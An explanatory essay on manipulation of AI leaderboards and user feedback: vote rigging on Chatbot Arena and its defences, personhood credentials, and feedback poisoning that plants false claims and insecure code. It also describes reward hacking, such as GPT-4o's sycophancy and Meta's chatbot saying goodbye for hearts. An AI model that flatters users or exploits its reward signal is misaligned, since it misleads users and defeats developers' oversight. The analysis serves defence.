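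Min and colleagues conclude that rigging hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, though their main comparison used 20,000. The hundreds of votes aren't directly comparable with the "thousand votes" in the earlier study, which left out all the battles where the target model didn't appear. With those battles included, moving a model one place in that study took between 9,000 and 196,000 prompts. The newer method is therefore a much bigger improvement than the two headline figures suggest.

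The newer method requires the attacker to recognise every model, not just one. The researchers' classifier for 25 models was right about 79% of the time. In a smaller simulation that used such a classifier and about 23,000 historical votes, one version of the method raised a model by about five places on average and the other by about three. In the larger simulation, the gain was eight places when the attacker couldn't identify the models in 10% of battles, and four to six when the attacker couldn't identify them in half. Hiding the names therefore still helps even when some attackers can identify the models.

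### Making false votes expensive

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × v + d

where N is the number of prompts or votes the attacker needs, m the number that Arena allows per account, a the price of an account, v the cost of each prompt or vote, and d the cost of building the classifier. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

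Moving a model from second to first took 45,000 prompts. The account prices and the cap in this table are invented, but the other costs come from the paper.

| Defence | Cost of 45,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| 100 prompts per account, with accounts at $1 each | $890 |
| 100 prompts per account, with accounts at $20 each | $9,440 |
| Arena rejects every repeated prompt, which adds about $2.20 per prompt | About $99,000 |

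Requiring a log-in does little to stop an attacker if accounts are cheap. Rejecting repeated prompts looks far more effective if the attacker has to train a new classifier for each prompt, which would bring the cost of an attack to $99,000. But Min and colleagues found that their classifier still recognised models on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so the real cost may be much lower. Even $99,000 is only a fifth of what a developer may pay for a small contract for preference data.

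Arena could also estimate how ordinary visitors vote and flag anyone whose record would be very unlikely for an honest voter. The researchers set the threshold at 1%, so the test would wrongly flag about one honest voter in a hundred. An attacker can avoid being flagged by following the public ranking in battles that don't matter to them. Arena could respond by publishing scores with small random errors so that anyone who copied the errors would stand out, but everyone else who used the ranking would get the errors too.

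Min and colleagues tested a filter that drops individual surprising votes. At its strictest setting, the filter dropped a vote for the weaker model whenever the stronger one had more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a looser filter.

I think this filter would do more harm than good. Suppose model A really wins 75% of its battles against model B. Of 100 honest votes, the filter would discard the 25 for B and keep the 75 for A, so A would appear to win every time. The filter would similarly hurt a new model that was better than the old favourites if its first score were too low.

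The researchers who worked with Arena acknowledge that none of these defences stops a developer that can afford to hire many real people. Amazon has the same weakness, because the recruits there were real customers.

### What Arena uses now

The researchers told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on the defences. Arena already used software from the security company Cloudflare to block bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. It was adding a log-in and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. Min and colleagues, who contacted Arena a month later, also mention daily limits on votes from each internet address.

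LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the site's rules, named Sybil attacks as a concern. In a Sybil attack, someone gains extra influence by running many accounts that appear to be different people. The policy described the planned log-in as optional. An optional log-in would not by itself stop an attacker, who could stay logged out, but it would help if Arena gave more weight to votes from people who logged in.

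It is unclear which of these defences Arena uses in late 2026. The April 2026 policy covers how Arena tests and selects models, but not bot checks, log-ins or limits on voting. Arena may have good reason to keep some details from attackers, but without them readers of the ranking can't judge how well Arena keeps out false votes.

Arena argues that anyone can audit the ranking, because it publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but if the published votes include false ones, repeating the calculation will produce the same wrong ranking.

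### Honest votes and 27 private models

Even if Arena solved these problems and every vote came from a careful person with no stake in the result, the ranking could still be misleading, because developers can test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions leading up to its Llama 4 release.

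Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Suppose Meta had submitted 27 copies of one model, and each score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A seller could do the same on Amazon by listing one kettle under 27 names and deleting all but the best-rated listing, even if every review came from an honest, verified buyer.

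Arena replied that the effect is small and temporary. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes then reduce the gain towards zero. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of battles. Few users would notice that difference, but it might still move the model up a place or two in the rankings where scores are close.

New honest votes shrink the error. If a score that is 20 points too high rests on 1,000 votes, another 1,000 honest votes will cut the error to about 10 points, and 9,000 will cut it to about 2. But the first score comes out while the model is in the news, before later votes can correct it.

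Real versions differ, so the winner may be better. Arena reasonably considers it good that testing helps developers find their best models, but "best" here means best at pleasing Arena's visitors with the questions they like to ask. A developer that keeps choosing versions this way may end up with a model that suits Arena's visitors better than other users.

Developers can also train their models on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's battles. When Singh's team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge. So the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters, but it suggests that access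 to the data is valuable.

Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of an open model. Arena rejected a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the ranking and gave 40.9% as the correct figure for open models. The lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose developers don't release everything used to make them. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source and open-weight models together received 38.6% of the data, close to Arena's figure.

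The team discloses that several of its members worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the site, and that the study began because Arena seemed to be showing one of those models too rarely. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, and that its rules on private tests had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues say Cohere submitted private versions only to measure the benefit of doing so.

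"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit developers to three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw the models. But Arena now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that publishes a score shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Choosing the best of several private versions can inflate a model's first score, and these changes deal with that fairly well, provided that people who quote the score mention the label.

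### How a personhood credential works

Certifying voters might make Sybil attacks harder, but it can't correct for developers choosing which scores to publish. Arena could ask for passports, as Outlier does, but many people wouldn't hand one over to try a chatbot for free. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) examines a less intrusive option, a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

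An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a person who hasn't already received one of its credentials. Part of the check happens offline, for example through a visit or a physical document. The holder then keeps the credential on a phone or another device.

When the holder joins a website, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The site also receives a pseudonym for the holder. One way to create the pseudonym is to put a secret number from the credential and the site's name through a one-way calculation, so that nobody can work backwards from the pseudonym to the secret.

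A credential holder always gets the same pseudonym on Arena, so Arena could refuse to open a second account for that person or to readmit them after a ban. The holder gets a different pseudonym on any other site. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can connect the two pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If Arena accepted credentials from three issuers, one person might open three accounts. Someone who wanted 40 accounts would still need the credentials of at least 14 people. Accepting only one issuer would stop people from opening extra accounts this way, but it would exclude those who couldn't or wouldn't use that issuer and give one organisation power over who can vote.

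The design relies on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography, which Adler and colleagues thought was the case in 2024. If anyone found a weakness in the cryptography, with or without AI, the issuer would have to replace it and might have to reissue every credential.

### What a credential would prove about a voter

| Claim | What a personhood credential shows |
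|---|---|
| Identity | A real person received it, but deliberately not which person |
| Uniqueness | The person has one account for each issuer that the site accepts |
| Continuity | The same credential has come back, but perhaps in someone else's hands |
| Exposure | Nothing, though Arena's own log covers this |
| Attention | Nothing |
| Competence | Nothing |
| Disinterest | Nothing |

A proof-of-personhood credential is much better evidence than an email address or phone number that a voter has only one account. It would also improve the statistical tests for strange voting, since an attacker couldn't escape a suspicious record by opening a new account.

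But people could lend or sell their credentials, just as people rent out Outlier accounts. The privacy protections would make this harder to police. If Arena caught someone renting out a credential, it could ban that pseudonym on its own site, but it couldn't warn other sites because it wouldn't know the person's pseudonyms there. Repeated face scans would make lending harder, but they would take away the privacy that makes the credential attractive.

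A holder could also let an AI agent cast the votes. The credential would prove that the account belonged to a person, but not that the person had read the replies.

One person's influence on the rankings depends on how many votes Arena allows each person. For example, Arena could require a credential and accept 20 votes a day from each holder.

| Attack | Battles needed | One person | 100 people |
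|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first place, voting only on the target | 45,000 | Over six years | 23 days |
| Min and colleagues' main experiment | 20,000 | Almost three years | 10 days |
| An attack that needs only 500 votes | 500 | 25 days | One day |

A credential combined with a daily limit would seriously hinder one person attempting either of the first two attacks alone. It would do little against the third, which one real person could complete in less than a month without borrowing anyone else's credential.

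A developer might not need to rent credentials either. If 1,000 of its employees each voted in 20 battles, they would supply the 20,000 votes in one day, and each would be a real person with one account. Logging in with company email might reveal that they worked for the same firm, but an anonymous credential would hide this. Arena would have to notice the pattern in the votes themselves.

### Credentials in use

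Several existing schemes come close to this design. Adler and colleagues single out British Columbia's Person Credential as particularly relevant and also mention the European Union's digital identity wallets. EU rules adopted in 2024 require member states to offer residents such a wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet that can prove its holder is over 18 counts as a personhood credential only if it also limits each person to one pseudonym per site and keeps those pseudonyms unlinkable. Estonia's national identity card also uses cryptography, but it isn't designed to hide who is using it.

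The best-known private scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which has issued credentials since 2023 to people who let a device scan their irises. Its co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, whose models compete on Arena. If Arena accepted only World's credentials, other developers could reasonably object that a competitor's chief executive had an interest in the company deciding who could vote.

The April 2026 policy doesn't mention personhood credentials. Requiring them would exclude anyone without access to an issuer Arena accepted. The researchers who worked with Arena also warn that people may use the site differently once they have to log in. The remaining voters might have different tastes from current voters, so the ranking could change even if nobody had been cheating.

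Arena could avoid this by making the credential an optional badge instead of a requirement for voting. It could then publish a second ranking based only on votes from people with the credential. A model that did much better in the open ranking would deserve a closer look, although the two groups of voters might have different tastes, as TripAdvisor and Expedia reviewers might.

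## Feedback from people who have used ChatGPT

OpenAI knows a good deal about the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, far more than Arena knows about its voters. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a logged-in user is the closest match in AI rating to a verified purchase, because OpenAI's own records show that the account asked the question and received the reply being rated.

These users usually have no stake in the result. Even so, OpenAI believes their feedback helped to make ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025.

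### From a thumbs-up to a reward

A user who gives a thumbs-up has approved one reply without seeing another to compare it with, so the developer can't put that rating straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta dealt with this for its own chatbot, using the heart that users can add to a reply. The same method works with a thumbs-up.

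The developer first labels each past reply 1 if the user added a heart and 0 if not. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so Meta built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had one. A reward model then learns to predict the probability that a reply will get a heart, given the conversation so far. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. When the model predicts 10%, for example, the penalty is 2.30 for a reply that got a heart and 0.11 for one that didn't. These labels count a missing heart as a "no", although many people who like a reply don't add one.

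Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot. It rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, using reward models trained on expert annotators' choices, and gave the predicted hearts a different weight in each. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
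| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Training can exploit even honest feedback. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

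The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with live test results. But hearts measure only whether people liked a reply. Users seldom added them to refusals, for instance, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

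OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 with more detail.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

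OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, which can miss problems that only the combination causes. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. The flattering reply wins once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight. Two changes that each give it 20% would pass separate tests, because the honest reply would still win by 0.8 to 0.4. Together they give it 40%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

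The results of OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those users seemed to like it. However, OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a measure, so the test partly measured what training had rewarded and was a poor way to find out whether that reward was a mistake.

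OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

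By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How much the buttons contributed

It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". The best test would be to train the same model again without the thumbs signal and compare the two, but neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI also doesn't say how much weight it gave the signal. It found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

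OpenAI's two accounts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. The first describes thumbs data as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second describes an additional signal that arrived with this update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data less directly.

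The late April update can't explain all of the trouble, because some of it started earlier. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Paid raters can reward flattery too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier research on human preference data in which people tended to choose replies that matched a user's views. Replacing users with paid raters therefore wouldn't remove the problem, although paid raters can follow instructions to penalise flattery.

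### What OpenAI and Meta do with feedback now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback, but didn't explain how. OpenAI said it was working on better measures of ChatGPT's long-term usefulness, and that it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are a doubtful safeguard against flattery if, as the New York Times reported, they were the reason OpenAI released the April update.

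Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a more direct remedy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is good evidence that a developer can counteract sycophancy once it is measured, though the method doesn't help with biases nobody has thought to measure.

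OpenAI continued to learn from users with GPT-5. The system included a router that sends each prompt to either a fast model or a slower one. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and measured correctness.

Meta became more cautious about using reactions as a reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict a thumbs-up and found that the predictions generally agreed with trained annotators' preferences. But they decided that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

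- Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied by activity. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising, say, a romantic role-play, without judging the reply.
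- A reaction often reflected the user's mood from earlier in the conversation.

Meta now uses the predictions only to help choose training examples. Its system generates several replies to a prompt, ranks them on a combination of scores and trains the model on the best one. The main score still comes from annotators' preferences. This is safer than using the predictions as a direct reward because the thumbs-up score can only help choose among replies that existing models already produce. Meta found thumbs-ups too easy to exploit even though its goal for these characters was to increase engagement, which is much closer to popularity than to truth.

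### Feedback from someone who wants to mislead

User feedback could reward flattery without anyone cheating, but a user could also press the feedback buttons dishonestly. A false review misleads the shoppers who read it, whereas false feedback may change the product for everybody if a developer trains on it.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack by one user with no special access. The attacker could write prompts and press feedback buttons, but couldn't write the model's replies. They got the model to produce a false claim some of the time, then approved the claim whenever it appeared.

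In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small open model on 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of them from the attacker. The false claims were about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities wouldn't have revealed the attack.

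A large amount of honest feedback gave little protection. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 examples from the attacker among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. The number of false examples mattered more than their share of the total.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. At the volumes in the main experiments, the invented facts didn't carry over to open answers. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Encouraging a bad habit was easier than teaching a new fact. After an attack with 200 examples, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks. With a second training method, the multiple-choice figure for the invented animal was only 11%.

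Hillel and colleagues trained open models themselves rather than testing a deployed system, and a company may filter its feedback in ways that outsiders can't see. They also trained directly on the feedback, whereas Meta first trained a reward model on a million examples and balanced it against helpfulness and safety. The study shows that the method has this weakness, but not that anyone has changed ChatGPT this way.

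Requiring a record of use does little to deter attackers from submitting false ratings, because people can use ChatGPT for free. Limiting how many ratings each account can submit would help more. If a developer accepted no more than five ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker would need at least 20 accounts to submit 100 false ratings in one round.

### People who contradict themselves

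An honest user may press a rating button without having much of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four ways to detect this in rating data. A developer can ask the same question again later, change the wording but not the meaning, reverse the order of the options, or check whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Someone with a settled preference should give roughly the same answer each time.

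The researchers applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

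PRISM included 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave an ordinary greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. In one of those 14, someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That person may have thought the answer was balanced the first time and evasive the second.

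Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This happened because inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors didn't cancel out. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

In principle, this kind of filtering should preserve real disagreement, because it compares each rater's answers with one another and not with the majority's. A rater who always finds a prompt harmless when everyone else finds it harmful would pass. This makes it fairer than dropping people for low agreement with others.

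The objection has some merit because of how the scale works. A rater who gives every alarming prompt between 90 and 100 can never score two of them 15 points apart, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. The filter may therefore favour people with extreme views, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. A rater can also answer inconsistently because they are torn between two real considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers contain some information, and recommend interpreting them with caution instead of discarding them all.

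The researchers also leave open whether filtering produces better models. The closest evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who had three annotators judge each pair of replies. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs matched the annotators on 70.9% of unanimous test pairs. One trained on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for every pair matched them on 71.0%, so leaving out the contested pairs did not improve agreement. This experiment concerned disagreement between annotators, not annotators contradicting themselves. The annotators were also judging how engaging a reply was, so stricter filtering might still help with factual questions.

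A developer would do better to calculate its results with and without the inconsistent raters and investigate any large difference. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, removing the more lenient ones without disclosing it changes whose views the results reflect.

These checks require the same person to rate the same thing twice, so they would be hard to apply to ChatGPT's buttons. Users rarely see the same reply again unless the developer arranges it.

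Ratings might also depend on the rater's condition at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing work could change which replies paid raters prefer. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences might shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this. The paper sets out five testable predictions and a plan for an audit but reports no results, so the idea is still a hypothesis. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare ordinary replies.

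### When people find out that an answer was wrong

Someone who buys a kettle uses it every morning, so they will notice if it leaks after three weeks and can leave a bad review. Someone who asks ChatGPT when a treaty was signed reads the answer in a few seconds and may press the thumbs-up at once. If the date is wrong, the user may never find out, or may find out only after the rating has become part of the training data.

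On Amazon, what buyers learn later about a product partly corrects false reviews. Once the sellers in the Facebook groups stopped buying five-star reviews, disappointed customers left more one-star reviews. Ratings of false answers aren't corrected this way if users remain satisfied.

People miss errors even when they are looking for them. To check an automatic fact-checker, OpenAI had people independently assess claims from ChatGPT's answers. They agreed with the software 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the software tended to catch more of the real errors than the people did. Ordinary users who aren't checking for errors presumably miss more.

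Training a model on users' approval can teach it to be overconfident. Suppose a confident answer to a certain kind of hard question is wrong half the time, and users who rate it approve unless they notice a mistake. If they notice one mistake in five, they approve of 90% of the confident answers. If they approve of only 60% of answers that admit to being unsure, training will favour the confident answers. If they noticed every mistake, they would approve of just 50% of the confident answers, and training would favour admitting doubt.

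The contrast with retail has exceptions. Parents who buy a supplement that is supposed to make their child taller can't easily tell whether it worked, so a verified purchase is little evidence about that claim. And some ChatGPT users learn quickly whether an answer was good, for example when they run code or cook from a recipe.

A developer could ask users to rate an answer later, as Airbnb did when it sent guests a reminder to leave a review about a week after their stay. A user who has tried a piece of code for a week knows much more about it than one who has only read it. Asking later would help much less with an answer about the date of a treaty, because most users would have no reason to look it up in the meantime.
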